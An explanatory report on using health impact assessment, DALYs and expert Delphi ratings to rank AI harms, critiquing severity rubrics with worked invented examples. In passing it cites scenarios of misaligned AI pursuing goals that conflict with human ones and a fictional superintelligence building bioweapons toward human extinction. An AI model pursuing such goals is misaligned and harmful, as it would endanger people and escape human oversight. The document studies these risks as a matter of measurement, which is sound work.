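# Using health impact assessment and burden-of-disease methods to rank AI harms by severity

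## The task and the health measures it borrows

Public health agencies regularly compare causes of harm as different as malaria, smoking, road crashes and depression, which compete for the same budgets. Researchers have been developing methods for these comparisons since the 1980s. Health impact assessment (HIA) is a staged procedure for judging how a policy, project or technology will affect a population's health and who will bear the effects. Burden-of-disease studies express death and illness from hundreds of causes in one unit, the disability-adjusted life year (DALY). Applied to artificial intelligence, these methods would put asthma caused by living near power plants that supply data centres, ill health after job loss, and a pandemic started with a model's help in a single list. It remains an open question whether the numbers for such different harms are comparable enough to rank.

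Regulators and funders need to rank AI harms because they cannot address them all at once. Suppose a regulator has the staff to write only one rule this year. One draft would reduce a harm that is slight for each person but nearly certain and spread over millions. The other would lower the chance of a disaster that will probably never happen. A funder with one grant faces the same choice. European lawmakers also faced it when they drafted the AI Act. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) points out that the proposal's preamble would class a system as high-risk in light of "both the severity of the possible harm and its probability of occurrence". To apply that test, someone must define harm, measure it, and add it up over everyone affected.

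### Severity, probability and expected burden

The task is to rank harm pathways, which are causal chains from the building or use of AI to a loss that people suffer. In one pathway, a data centre draws more power, a gas plant burns more fuel to supply it, fine particles drift over a town, and some residents die of heart disease earlier than they otherwise would. Catastrophes can also be described as pathways. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) maps a fictional scenario in three steps, from a hazard (a superintelligent AI) through an event (the AI makes bioweapons and drones) to a consequence (human extinction). On paper, this fictional pathway looks as solid as the pollution pathway, which is based on decades of research.

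Severity means how bad a harm is if it happens, as distinct from how likely it is. Everyday speech runs the two together. *AI Harmonics* (2025) defines severity as the magnitude or intensity of the negative impacts when an AI system malfunctions, is misused or has unintended consequences, and likelihood plays no part in that definition. To get the expected burden of a pathway, an analyst lists the possible outcomes, multiplies the loss in each by its probability, and adds up the products:

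expected burden = (probability of outcome 1 × loss in outcome 1) + (probability of outcome 2 × loss in outcome 2) + …

Every figure in the following example is invented. Harm A is certain to take one day of healthy life from each of a million people this year. Harm B is a disaster that would kill a million people, each with 40 years left to live, and that otherwise does no harm. Nobody is sure how likely B is, so it has two rows in the table.

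| Harm | Loss if it happens (healthy years) | Probability this year | Expected burden (healthy years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | about 2,740 | certain | about 2,740 |
| B, more likely | 40 million | 1 in 10,000 | 4,000 |
| B, less likely | 40 million | 1 in 100,000 | 400 |

B is roughly 14,600 times as severe as A, whatever its probability. B's expected burden is somewhat higher than A's if B has a one in 10,000 chance of happening, and far lower if the chance is one in 100,000. The ranking by expected burden therefore depends on the probability of something that has never happened, which is the number with the least evidence behind it. The severity ranking is useful to someone planning emergency hospital capacity, who wants to know how bad things could get, but someone dividing a budget needs the probabilities as well.

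### The disability-adjusted life year

The example took "healthy years" for granted. The DALY gives the phrase an exact meaning: one DALY is one year of healthy life lost, through early death or through time lived in ill health. Turner, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)*, set out the arithmetic, which in its simplest form is:

DALY = YLL + YLD

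Years of life lost (YLL) are deaths multiplied by the remaining life expectancy at the age of death. Years lived with disability (YLD) are time spent in ill health multiplied by a disability weight, a number from 0 (full health) to 1 (equivalent to death) for how much health a condition takes away. Two lines of invented figures show how the parts combine:

- One person dies with 40 years of life remaining: 1 × 40 = 40 YLL.
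- Ten people are ill for a year with a condition of weight 0.2: 10 × 1 × 0.2 = 2 YLD.

If one cause produced both the death and the illness, its burden is 42 DALYs. Adding them this way also means that 200 people with that illness for a year count as much as the one death. A reader who finds that absurd objects either to the weight given to the illness or to adding deaths to illness at all, and the same objection applies to any ranking based on such sums.

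The DALY first appeared in 1993, in the World Bank's *World Development Report*. Its developers wanted to show the relative size of the losses from different diseases and injuries, and to give health planners a way to count what a treatment achieves, in DALYs averted. With a common unit, planners can compare the health benefits of a hepatitis treatment and a measles vaccine, which they couldn't do by counting liver failures. The DALY is less suited to AI harms because its current weights cover only losses of health, so a loss of privacy counts only if it makes somebody ill.

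Calculating expected burden means multiplying DALYs by probabilities, which adds another assumption, that people are neutral about risk. Turner and colleagues describe this assumption for the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a close relative of the DALY that counts healthy time gained rather than lost. Under the standard QALY model, people would be indifferent between one extra year for certain and a coin toss between two extra years and none. Studies of such survival gambles consistently find that people are not indifferent. A sure loss of 4,000 healthy years and a one in 10,000 chance of losing 40 million have the same expected burden, but the public can fear the second more without having miscalculated.

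### Burden studies, risk factors and money values

The Global Burden of Disease study (GBD), which made the DALY famous, is a recurring estimate of DALYs worldwide by disease, injury and risk factor. Work began in 1991, and the first results, published in 1993, covered 106 conditions and 10 risk factors in eight world regions for the year 1990 (Bhutta, 2025, *Global Burden of Disease 2023*). The latest edition, *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* (Hay, Ong and colleagues, 2025), covers 204 countries and territories.

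Even a study this mature is less reliable where records are thin. Bhutta notes that its estimates of the burden from child growth failure in Yemen and Sudan are several times lower than those for neighbouring Somalia and Ethiopia, a gap that does not match global figures on undernutrition. Missing data and the limits of modelling may explain part of the difference. A shared method and more than 17,000 collaborators cannot always make estimates for neighbouring countries comparable, so nobody should expect two AI harms to become comparable just because both are expressed in DALYs.

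The GBD covers risk factors as well as diseases. Death certificates don't list air pollution as the disease, so the study needs a way to work out how much heart disease and stroke to attribute to it. It uses comparative risk assessment, which assigns part of the disease burden to a risk factor by comparing actual exposure with a reference level. Analysts estimate how much people are exposed to the risk factor and how much it raises their chance of a given disease. From these estimates they compute a population-attributable fraction, as *The epidemiology and burden of atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease in China* does for each pair of risk and disease. If heart disease causes 10,000 DALYs in a region and the fraction for a pollutant is 5%, then 500 DALYs are attributed to the pollutant (again, invented figures). *Trends and cross-country inequalities in the global burden of Alzheimer's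 disease* describes the result as the potential reduction in burden if the population's exposure were to change. This is a counterfactual claim because it compares the actual world with one that nobody observes. For AI, the counterfactual is the world without the system or use in question.

Economists use a different common unit, money. The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the amount of money that governments assign to preventing one expected death. Suppose 100,000 people each face a one in 100,000 chance of dying from a pollutant this year, so one death is expected, and each would pay $100 to eliminate the risk. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent that death, which makes the VSL $10 million. This figure values small changes in risk across many people, not the life of a particular person. Regulators use it in cost-benefit analysis to compare the deaths a safety rule prevents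 with the cost of complying with the rule.

Money is an attractive unit for ranking AI harms because lost wages and stolen savings are already measured in it. But how much people would pay to avoid a harm depends on how much they have, and a VSL that follows local incomes puts a lower value on a death in a poor country. Turner and colleagues explain that the GBD instead applies the same life table and weights everywhere, so that a life in a poorer country does not count for less. Switching from DALYs to dollars could therefore reverse the ranking of two AI pathways if one mostly hurts people in rich countries and the other mostly hurts people in poor ones.

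### Health impact assessment

HIA is a procedure from another tradition. The National Research Council's *Improving Health in the United States* (2011) dates the field to the 1980s and 1990s. The World Health Organization (WHO) took it up to get health included in the environmental assessments of water-management projects. A draft paper for the WHO traces HIA to two origins, environmental impact assessment and a wish among policy analysts to consider health more fully. The second origin explains why HIA has been used for much more than dams and reservoirs. The first HIA in the United States done separately from environmental review, in San Francisco in 1999, examined a minimum-wage increase.

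The most widely cited definition of health impact assessment (HIA) comes from the WHO Regional Office for Europe's *Health Impact Assessment* (1999), known as the "Gothenburg consensus paper". It defines HIA as a combination of procedures, methods and tools for judging the potential effects of a policy, programme or project on a population's health, and how those effects are distributed within the population. Assessors first screen a proposal for plausible links to health, then decide which effects to study and in whom, and carry out the study. They publish a report, and the people with power over the proposal are supposed to change it accordingly. Affected people have a say in the process because the paper includes democracy and equity among HIA's governing values.

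A DALY total leaves out most of that. It measures how much health a population lost, and can be the same whether everyone lost a little or one poor district lost a lot. HIA, by contrast, need not produce a number, and the National Research Council cites observers who found no consistent approach or methods across its practice. Two teams could each carry out a sound HIA of a different AI pathway and leave a regulator unable to compare them. It makes sense to use HIA to identify which pathways and which people belong on the list, and to use burden methods to estimate the size of the harms where the evidence allows.

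### AI as a threat to health

Medical and public health writers have been describing advanced AI as a health threat for several years. In May 2023, health professionals from the UK, the US, Australia, Costa Rica and Malaysia called in *BMJ Global Health* for a halt to work on artificial general intelligence (AGI) until governments regulate it. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of thinking. The Irish Times' *AI poses risk to health of millions and could cause social division* (2023) reported that they saw a threat to humanity's existence. One of their examples of harm, though, was an AI-driven pulse oximeter that overestimated blood oxygen in patients with darker skin, which led doctors to undertreat them.

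Other papers cover a similarly wide range of harms. *Global health in the age of AI* (Faerron Guzmán, 2024) discusses harms ranging from algorithms that deny insurance to marginalised groups to misaligned systems that disrupt supply chains or threaten human existence. It proposes a global treaty, with the tobacco convention as one precedent. *Artificial intelligence's hidden environmental and public-health risks* (Domingo and Shomar, 2026) starts with emissions, water depletion and electronic waste, then discusses misinformation, mental health and labour displacement. *Artificial intelligence, recessionary pressures and population health* (Occhipinti, Prodan and colleagues, 2025) examines how generative AI could affect people's health through the economy.

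Armitage (2025) makes the fullest case that AI threatens public health, in *Artificial General Intelligence and Its Threat to Public Health*. Armitage argues that researchers have long known that unemployment damages health, so mass automation would be a public health problem even if AI never did anything hostile. The paper's table of threats lists both human extinction and compromised patient safety from tampering with monitoring equipment, but gives no size or probability for either. The table is enough to show that both are health matters, but it doesn't help a regulator choose between them.

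Some critics think catastrophic harms already get too much attention. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) accepts that long-term risks are serious but objects that superintelligence takes up too much of the debate while existing models urgently need governing. Part of this dispute is about values, which no estimate will settle. The rest is about the size and likelihood of the various harms, which burden methods are designed to estimate.

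As of December 2026, however, nobody appears to have published a DALY ranking across the full range of AI harms. Researchers have estimated the burden of single pathways, such as air pollution from data centres, and experts have rated many risks against each other, as 272 did for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) presents a way to prioritise harms without precise severity figures, for cases where those figures are missing or unreliable.

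The gap exists partly because nobody has a good measure of exposure to AI. Parikh, McCormick and colleagues argue in *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that AI has become a determinant of health, but that epidemiologists have no protocol for it like those they have for tobacco or air pollution. They separate personal exposure, when someone chooses to use a chatbot, from ambient exposure, when an insurer's algorithm handles the claim of a person who has never used a chatbot. In a survey they use, 57% of US adults reported using generative AI for at least one personal purpose, but the other 43% are not an unexposed comparison group. Developers also keep changing their models, so the exposure may differ between the start and end of a study. AI can also improve health, so estimates of its burden have to allow for negative values.

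Records of harm are no better. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) finds that authoritative single sources rarely exist, so it uses databases of news reports to set lower bounds. The size of the undercount must vary with the pathway. A suicide after long conversations with a chatbot may well reach the newspapers, but a fatal heart attack caused by particle pollution from a data centre's power plant looks like any other, and no reporter will record it as an AI incident.

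## Check what existing AI severity ratings can compare

When records of harm are limited, researchers often ask experts or software to rate each AI risk or incident on a scale from negligible to catastrophic. Such a scale is ordinal, meaning that it puts harms in order but the distances between its levels have no fixed size. A cardinal scale, such as DALYs or dollars, measures amounts, so an analyst can say that one harm is three times another and add the two together. Ranking harm pathways directly from a published table of severity ratings, without calculating DALYs, would save a regulator a lot of work if the ratings could support such a ranking.

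### The Delphi study of 272 experts

The obvious starting point is the table in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland published in June 2026. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see how the others answered and why, and may then revise their answers. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds, held between September and November 2025. Each expert needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantive contributions to research on AI risk and governance.

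The experts judged 24 risks, including discrimination, fraud, job loss, environmental harm and AI systems that pursue their own goals. Each expert rated the severity only of risks within their expertise, so the number of raters ranged from 163 for lack of transparency to 34 for environmental harm. The category with the fewest raters includes data centre pollution, where epidemiology can contribute most.

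For each risk, an expert spread 100 points over five levels of harm (negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic) according to how likely each level was between 2025 and 2030, so ten points on "catastrophic" meant a 10% chance. Experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new AI-specific safeguards. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The team deliberately kept the second description short, and concedes that different experts may have imagined different policies.

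These five risks had the highest mean severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Probability of catastrophic harm by 2030 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
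| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe in this scenario. With pragmatic mitigations, mean severity fell for every risk, but no risk's chance of catastrophe fell below 5%, and five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities (12%), weapons and cyberattacks (12%), environmental harm (12%), power centralisation (11%), and inequality and unemployment (11%).

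The order within the top five is fragile, because only 0.05 points separate first place from fifth and the intervals for catastrophic harm overlap. Ranking by the chance of catastrophe instead of mean severity would move competitive dynamics from joint first to fourth. The team also asked all the experts to pick the three risks that worried them most, which required no severity scale. Their answers produced a third order, in which overreliance on AI came eighth, compared with twentieth by severity.

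The list also mixes causes with their effects. In *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, told Burnham that competition between developers is "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". In a harm pathway, a race between companies would be an early link, and the deaths or losses would come at the end. An analyst who added the race's burden to that of a cyberattack it led to would count the same victims twice. Categories also overlap when one harm fits two of them, as when an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

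For this reason, MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) cautions readers against combining the probabilities into one figure. A reader might calculate, for example, that if 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%, but nobody in the study estimated such a figure.

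The probabilities experts give for different AI harms can be compared only if "catastrophe" means roughly the same thing for each harm. Under pragmatic mitigations, experts put the chance of catastrophe at 11% from inequality and unemployment, and at 9% from AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with human ones. Without a shared meaning, these figures don't show that inequality and unemployment are slightly more likely than misaligned AI to end in catastrophe.

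### A million deaths or 100 billion dollars

The experts used a rubric that describes each of the five severity levels for ten types of harm: physical harm, infrastructure damage, property damage, financial loss, environmental damage, toxic content, differential treatment, human and civil rights, democratic norms, and privacy. Level 5, catastrophic, begins at 1 million deaths for physical harm and at $100 billion for financial loss. For democratic norms, it means global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in. When a risk could cause several types of harm, MIT FutureTech, the group behind the study, told experts to use the highest level that any of them reached.

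The value of a statistical life (VSL) can quickly test whether the entries on one level match. The following illustrative calculation uses a VSL of $10 million, counts the "casualties" of level 3 as deaths, and starts level 4 at 100 deaths because level 3 ends at 99.

| Level | Deaths in the rubric | Those deaths at $10 million each | Financial loss in the rubric | Ratio at the lower bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
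| 3, substantial | 1 to 99 | $10 million to $990 million | $1 million to $100 million | 10 |
| 4, severe | 100 to 1 million | $1 billion to $10 trillion | $100 million to $10 billion | 10 |
| 5, catastrophic | over 1 million | over $10 trillion | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | 100 |

A million deaths come to $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial loss that gets the same rating. A different VSL would not fix this, because the mismatch changes from level to level. One death is equivalent to $1 million at the lower bounds of levels 3 and 4, but to $100,000 at level 5. An expert who followed the scale exactly would therefore have valued a death at one-tenth as much when rating the worst harms as when rating moderate ones.

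Level 5 also has no upper limit. It covers both a disaster that kills 1 million people and the extinction of all 8 billion or so. Two risks with the same 12% chance of catastrophe could therefore differ by a factor of about 8,000 in how many people the catastrophe would kill, even without counting future generations. Forecasting tournaments have used a much higher threshold for catastrophe, around 800 million deaths, and their probabilities for 2030 are well below 1%.

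One panellist pointed out that if a million software engineers who earn $100,000 each are out of work for a year, they lose $100 billion in wages, which the rubric counts as a catastrophe. The panellist thought this could easily happen in a future that goes well for society as a whole, and called the question "severely flawed". So some of the 11% for inequality and unemployment may reflect a year of job losses among software engineers, while the 9% for misaligned AI presumably includes scenarios in which most people die. The two figures measure different things, and the published averages don't show how much each scenario contributes to them.

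The category that combines weapons and cyberattacks has the same problem. Another panellist wrote that AI-assisted cyberattacks already cost far more than the catastrophic threshold, so by that measure the catastrophe has already happened. This person put the threshold at $20 billion a year, apparently by dividing $100 billion over five years. An expert thinking of an engineered pandemic would have given a much lower probability to a far worse event, and the study's 21% averages both kinds of answer.

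The instruction to take the highest level makes matters worse, because the rating then reflects only the worst type of harm. Suppose one AI failure costs investors $100 billion and physically hurts nobody, while another kills 10 million people, wrecks a continent's economy and brings down several democracies. Both get a 5. A burden estimate would be zero or close to it for the first failure, while for the second it would add together the deaths, injuries and illnesses.

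Panellists also disagreed about the counterfactual. One gave the example of a statistical estimate of kidney function that works less well for some patients, so that fewer of them receive transplants and more die waiting. The rating could count all of those deaths, or only those in excess of what would happen under the most plausible alternative, which might be an expensive blood test that the same patients' insurance would not cover. The rubric does not specify which to count, so two experts with identical beliefs about the world could give different ratings.

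*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* anticipates much of this criticism. It says that entries on the same level might not be equivalent, and suggests that authoritarian lock-in could be closer to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. The research team suspects that some experts focused on whichever harm was easiest to quantify, such as money. They also warn that small changes to the rubric could push individual risks across the 10% line, which they describe as a reference point and not an objective threshold. None of the ten types covers harm to animals or to AI systems themselves. After experts struggled to rate the welfare of AI systems, the team left that risk out of its main charts.

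The thresholds were hard to set. Level 5 originally started at a loss of $10 billion, but six experts in a pilot test found this too low because some risks already do more damage than that every year. The team raised it to $100 billion but still ended Level 4 at $10 billion, so losses between $10 billion and $100 billion had no level. The team knowingly accepted this gap because a sixth level would have made the survey more demanding without a matching gain in precision.

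The team says it needed some rubric to get estimates across very different kinds of harm, and used the best scale it could find. It regards some imprecision as unavoidable when a single scale has to cover 24 categories. Without written anchors, each expert would have relied on a private idea of "catastrophic", and the answers would have been even harder to interpret. But sharing a rubric does not make an 11% for one risk comparable with a 9% for another. The team proposes a separate Delphi study to agree on better anchors. To succeed, its participants would have to agree on how many deaths are as bad as the loss of a democracy, which is much harder than comparing illnesses with disability weights.

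The mismatch matters for policy as well as for ranking. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* argues that most established frameworks for governing risk would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. Its examples are guidelines from two US agencies that manage dams, where the catastrophe is a flood that drowns people. A dam engineer would certainly find a 10% chance of a million drownings intolerable, but it isn't clear that the engineer, or anyone else, has a settled view about a 10% chance of losing $100 billion in wages worldwide.

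### Why averages of levels mislead

The mean severities in the study raise a further difficulty, which would remain even if every entry on a level matched. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains the calculation. Each level gets its number from 1 to 5, and the "expected severity" is the average of those numbers weighted by their probabilities. For a risk with a 20% chance of negligible harm, 30% minor, 30% substantial, 15% severe and 5% catastrophic, the sum is:

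(0.20 × 1) + (0.30 × 2) + (0.30 × 3) + (0.15 × 4) + (0.05 × 5) = 2.55

This has the same form as the formula for expected burden but uses level numbers instead of losses. The average therefore treats the step from negligible to minor as equal to the step from severe to catastrophic. In the rubric's financial column, however, the lower bounds rise from $10,000 for level 2 to $1 million, $100 million and then $100 billion, so each step multiplies the minimum loss by at least a hundred.

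Treating severity levels as equally spaced can reverse a ranking. For example, suppose two risks, R and S, cause only financial loss. R is certain to do severe harm, so its expected severity is 4.0. S has a 60% chance of substantial harm and a 40% chance of catastrophic harm, so its expected severity is 3.8 and it ranks below R. But R costs at most $10 billion, the top of level 4, while S has an expected cost of at least 40% of $100 billion, or $40 billion, which is at least four times as much.

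An analyst could replace the numbers 1 to 5 with 1, 100, 10,000 and so on, which would be closer to the financial column. The catastrophic level would then determine nearly every ranking, and the experts disagreed most about the probabilities for that level. Either set of numbers adds an assumption that the experts didn't supply.

### Harm categories and incident scores

The Delphi team took its types of harm from a framework by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which Hoffmann and Frase presented in *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (2023). Under this framework, an AI harm has four elements: an entity that suffered, the harm itself, an AI system, and a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm. Hoffmann and Frase distinguish tangible harms, such as injury and financial loss, from intangible ones, such as discrimination or loss of privacy,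 and they expect users to adapt the definitions to their own purposes. The framework helps people sort harms consistently, but it was not designed to weigh one type against another. The Delphi team combined it with severity scales published in 2024 by Simon Mylius, who later became one of the study's many co-authors.

Requiring a direct link works for events that someone can investigate, such as a self-driving car crash, but much less well for harms that appear only in statistics, such as deaths from particle pollution.

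MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* applies a related scale to past events. A language-model pipeline built by Arcola AI processes reports from the AI Incident Database, which accepts submissions from the public and specialists. It rates each incident on a five-level scale for each of 13 types of harm. Ten of these come from CSET, and the tracker adds psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's ability to know what is true) and child sexual exploitation and abuse. According to MIT, the pipeline's ratings match the consensus of human experts about as closely as two experts' ratings match each other.

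The tracker rates incidents that have already happened, so its ratings involve no guess about probability. They therefore measure severity more directly than the Delphi study's averages, which combine how bad an outcome would be with how likely it is. The tracker also rates each type of harm separately, so a reader can compare the physical harm in one incident with that in another. However, MIT says that a scale for individual incidents does not capture diffuse harms that build up across many events, such as labour displacement.

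Suppose 10,000 firms each use AI to replace ten workers, and each worker loses $50,000 in wages. The loss at each firm is $500,000, which the Delphi rubric would class as minor. Across all the firms, 100,000 people lose $5 billion, which is severe. A database that records each firm's layoffs separately would contain 10,000 minor incidents and no severe ones. In practice it would contain hardly any of them, because volunteers do not write reports about layoffs that small.

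The Delphi study had the opposite problem, because it used thresholds suited to a single incident to rate five years of worldwide harm. "Negligible" financial loss means less than $10,000. One panellist remarked that a single lawyer who files a brief with AI-invented content could easily cost a client that much. Others gave the negligible level no points for some risks, reasoning that larger losses had already occurred. That left them with four or fewer of the five levels for telling those risks apart.

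### Ranking harms by concentration

Two papers already mentioned, *AI Harmonics* and *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, try to rank harms without assigning numbers to severity. This is sensible because people who read incident reports can often agree that one case was worse than another, but can't reliably say that it was four times worse. If an analyst assigns such a number anyway, the final ranking may depend more on that choice than on the incidents. Both papers start from the order of severity and measure how concentrated each type of harm is.

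The mathematics comes from the study of income inequality. Economists line people up from poorest to richest and plot the share of all income that goes to the poorest 10%, the poorest 20%, and so on. This plot, called the Lorenz curve, is a straight diagonal if everyone earns the same, and it sags further below the diagonal as more of the income goes to a few people. The Gini coefficient measures this sag, from 0 for perfect equality to almost 1 when one person in a large population has everything. A Lorenz zonoid is the region between the curve and its mirror image above the diagonal, and its area equals the Gini coefficient. With several variables, the region becomes a solid, and its volume measures how concentrated they are jointly.

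*AI Harmonics* applies an index of this family to annotated incidents. It finds that political and physical harms are the most concentrated types and recommends addressing them urgently. The index alone cannot justify that recommendation, because it measures how unevenly harm is spread, not how much harm there is.

Two invented harms with equally serious injuries show the difference. Harm A injures 100 people, 97 in one social group and one in each of three others. Harm B injures 1,000 people, 250 in each of the same four groups. The Gini coefficient across the groups is 0.72 for A and 0 for B, so a ranking by concentration puts A first, although B injures ten times as many people. If A injured a thousand times as many people in each group, its coefficient would still be 0.72.

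Concentration is still useful because it shows how harm is distributed, which a DALY total leaves out. A regulator who learns that 97 of 100 injuries fall on one group knows where to send inspectors. The index belongs in a second column of the table, beside an estimate of total loss.

### What an order can settle

An ordinal scale is enough for some decisions, such as a first sorting of a long list. It is quick, and experts can use it to rate harms that have no accepted unit, such as damage to elections. A regulator with 24 risks and a month to choose five for closer study could reasonably use the Delphi ratings, keeping in mind that the differences near the cut-off are small.

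The order of the severity levels can also support some firm comparisons. Suppose risk X is more likely than risk Y to cause at least minor harm, at least substantial harm, and so on up to catastrophe. Then X has the larger expected loss whatever numbers an analyst gives the levels, as long as the numbers rise with severity and are the same for both risks. MIT FutureTech plots one measure of this kind, the combined probability of substantial, severe or catastrophic harm, which depends only on the order of the levels. If X is more likely to cause at least substantial harm but Y is more likely to cause catastrophic harm, the order alone can't show which has the larger expected loss.

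The Delphi rubric equates a million deaths with $100 billion, which breaks the condition that levels be the same for both risks. Researchers could come closer to meeting that condition by asking for a separate rating for each type of harm and dropping the rule about the highest level. A pathway rated worse than another on deaths, money and rights would then rank above it without any exchange rate between the three. Most pairs of pathways probably couldn't be ranked this way. For example, data centre pollution may well kill more people in an ordinary year than AI-assisted fraud does, while fraud takes more money.

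Those mixed cases need a common unit, and so does any question about amounts. Without one, nobody can add up a small loss across a million people and compare the total with a single disaster, or subtract the lives an AI system saves from the deaths it causes. A funder also couldn't use the 24 ratings to work out whether lowering the chance of a catastrophe from 12% to 11% is worth more than halving a certain, substantial harm.

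## Define the harm pathways with a health impact assessment

Assessors have to decide where a pathway starts, whom it affects and which losses belong to it before they can convert those losses into DALYs. The Delphi experts mostly made these decisions individually and without writing them down, which is one reason their ratings are hard to compare. An HIA requires assessors to write the decisions down. Guides divide the work into four, five or six stages, but WHO's *Health impact assessment (HIA) methods* finds no significant differences between the guides' methods.

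### From screening to monitoring

Screening determines whether a proposal needs an HIA. WHO allows three answers: it does, it doesn't because the effects are already known, or it doesn't because they are negligible. The proposal is obvious for a road, but for AI a regulator first has to choose one, such as the release of a model, a hospital's purchase of a product built on it, or a law that lets insurers use it. The choice matters because recommendations must arrive well before the decision, and a hospital can't undo a developer's release. Regulators also need to be careful about calling an effect negligible, since losing an hour of sleep is a trivial harm for one user but not when a hundred million users each lose an hour.

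Screening shouldn't remove rare disasters either. *Health Impact Assessment International Best Practice Principles* (Winkler, Viliani et al., 2021) tells assessors to consider new infectious diseases, even if an outbreak is unlikely, when a project strongly affects contact between people, animals and ecosystems. By the same reasoning, an AI-assisted pandemic should stay on the list until someone has appraised it.

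In scoping, a steering group agrees which effects to study, in whom, over what area and period, and by what methods. A power plant or data centre has neighbours, so assessors know whom to involve. For a pilot assessment of a data centre in Pennsylvania, HEI Energy (2026), a research group that studies energy and health, planned to involve residents and local planning boards regularly and state regulators occasionally. A chatbot has users in dozens of countries and also affects people who have never used it. No steering group could include them all, so someone has to choose who will represent the rest.

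In appraisal, the main step, assessors describe the baseline, gather evidence, and estimate the effects on each group. For long projects, Winkler and colleagues want the baseline to allow for climate change. An AI baseline changes much faster, because people who lost access to one model would soon use another. WHO recommends quantitative risk assessment where exposure is clear and there is good evidence of how much illness rises with exposure (the dose-response relationship). Air pollution meets both conditions, but few other AI pathways do. For the rest, assessors have to rely on interviews, analogies and expert judgement, and note the gaps.

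Recommendations are changes to the proposal, such as adding a crossing to a planned road, and they should be technically sound, acceptable to the people affected, practical and affordable. Assessors have to name someone who can carry out each one, because a hospital can restrict an AI tool to certain patients but only the developer can retrain the model. The report then sets out the scope, the evidence, stakeholders' views and the assessors' conclusions. For AI, it should also state what access the assessors had and the exact version they tested, because a finding from March may not hold for a model with the same name in June.

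Monitoring shows whether anyone followed the recommendations and whether health changed. Assessors can track health outcomes, which is specific but expensive, or determinants of health such as income, air quality and access to care. Tracking the health outcomes of an AI system also requires records of who used it and whose cases it handled, which usually belong to the developer or the customer.

### Drawing a pathway as a causal chain

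A pathway diagram begins with a decision, and each arrow in it is a claim that one change produces another. Williams (2020), in *A Health Rights Impact Assessment Guide for Artificial Intelligence Projects*, warns that an AI health project can weaken a health system by drawing staff or money away from other care. Suppose a district adopts an app that detects skin cancer:

app adopted → ten nurses move from vaccination clinics to the app's follow-up clinics → fewer children are vaccinated → more children catch measles → some of them die

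The app also starts a second chain, in which earlier detection leads to earlier treatment and fewer cancer deaths. This chain depends on access to treatment, which is easy to leave out. As Williams points out, an app that diagnoses skin cancer does nothing for patients who can't get treatment.

Here is an illustrative calculation for one year of the programme, in which every figure is invented. The ten nurses would have vaccinated 20,000 children, half of those children get the vaccine elsewhere, and one in 1,000 of the rest dies of measles:

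20,000 × 0.5 × 0.001 = 10 deaths caused

The app finds 60 melanomas early, half of the patients can get treatment, and early treatment saves one in five of those treated:

60 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 6 deaths prevented

Writing out the links shows where evidence is missing. The district probably knows how many vaccinations a nurse gives, but it may not know how many families would go elsewhere. Errors also multiply along a chain. If each of the three numbers behind the measles deaths were twice as high, the total would rise eightfold, to 80.

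*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends tracing a pathway from both ends. Assessors working forward from the app would ask who operates it and find the nurses. Those working backward from measles deaths would find missed vaccinations, and then causes of those other than the app, such as a clinic that closed for reasons unrelated to AI. The backward search makes it harder to blame the app for every harm that occurs after it is introduced.

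### Choices that change the answer

The app's net effect depends on what the assessors compare it with and the period over which they count deaths. The next table uses the same invented figures and adds three assumptions: ten extra nurses would prevent as many deaths as the ten who moved, all the measles deaths occur within two years, and only one of the six cancer patients would have died within that time without treatment.

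| Comparison | Deaths caused | Deaths prevented | Net extra deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the app, the nurses would have stayed | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Without the app, the nurses would have left for private hospitals | 0 | 6 | −6 |
| Without the app, its funder would have paid for ten more vaccination nurses | 20 | 6 | 14 |
| The nurses would have stayed, and only deaths within two years count | 10 | 1 | 9 |

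The app is the same in every row. The third counterfactual suits a district that is deciding how to spend the money, and Williams notes that a 2019 WHO guideline on digital health warned against diverting resources from non-digital alternatives. For ranking harms that already exist, a counterfactual that removes the system and leaves the rest of the budget unchanged makes more sense. Either can be defended, but if a ranking uses one for the app and the other for data centres, the two results aren't comparable.

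The time horizon affects probabilities as well as deaths. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, and the years are independent, its chance of happening at least once in five years is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. The Delphi study's probabilities cover several years, so an analyst can't compare them with an annual count of pollution deaths without first converting both to the same time period.

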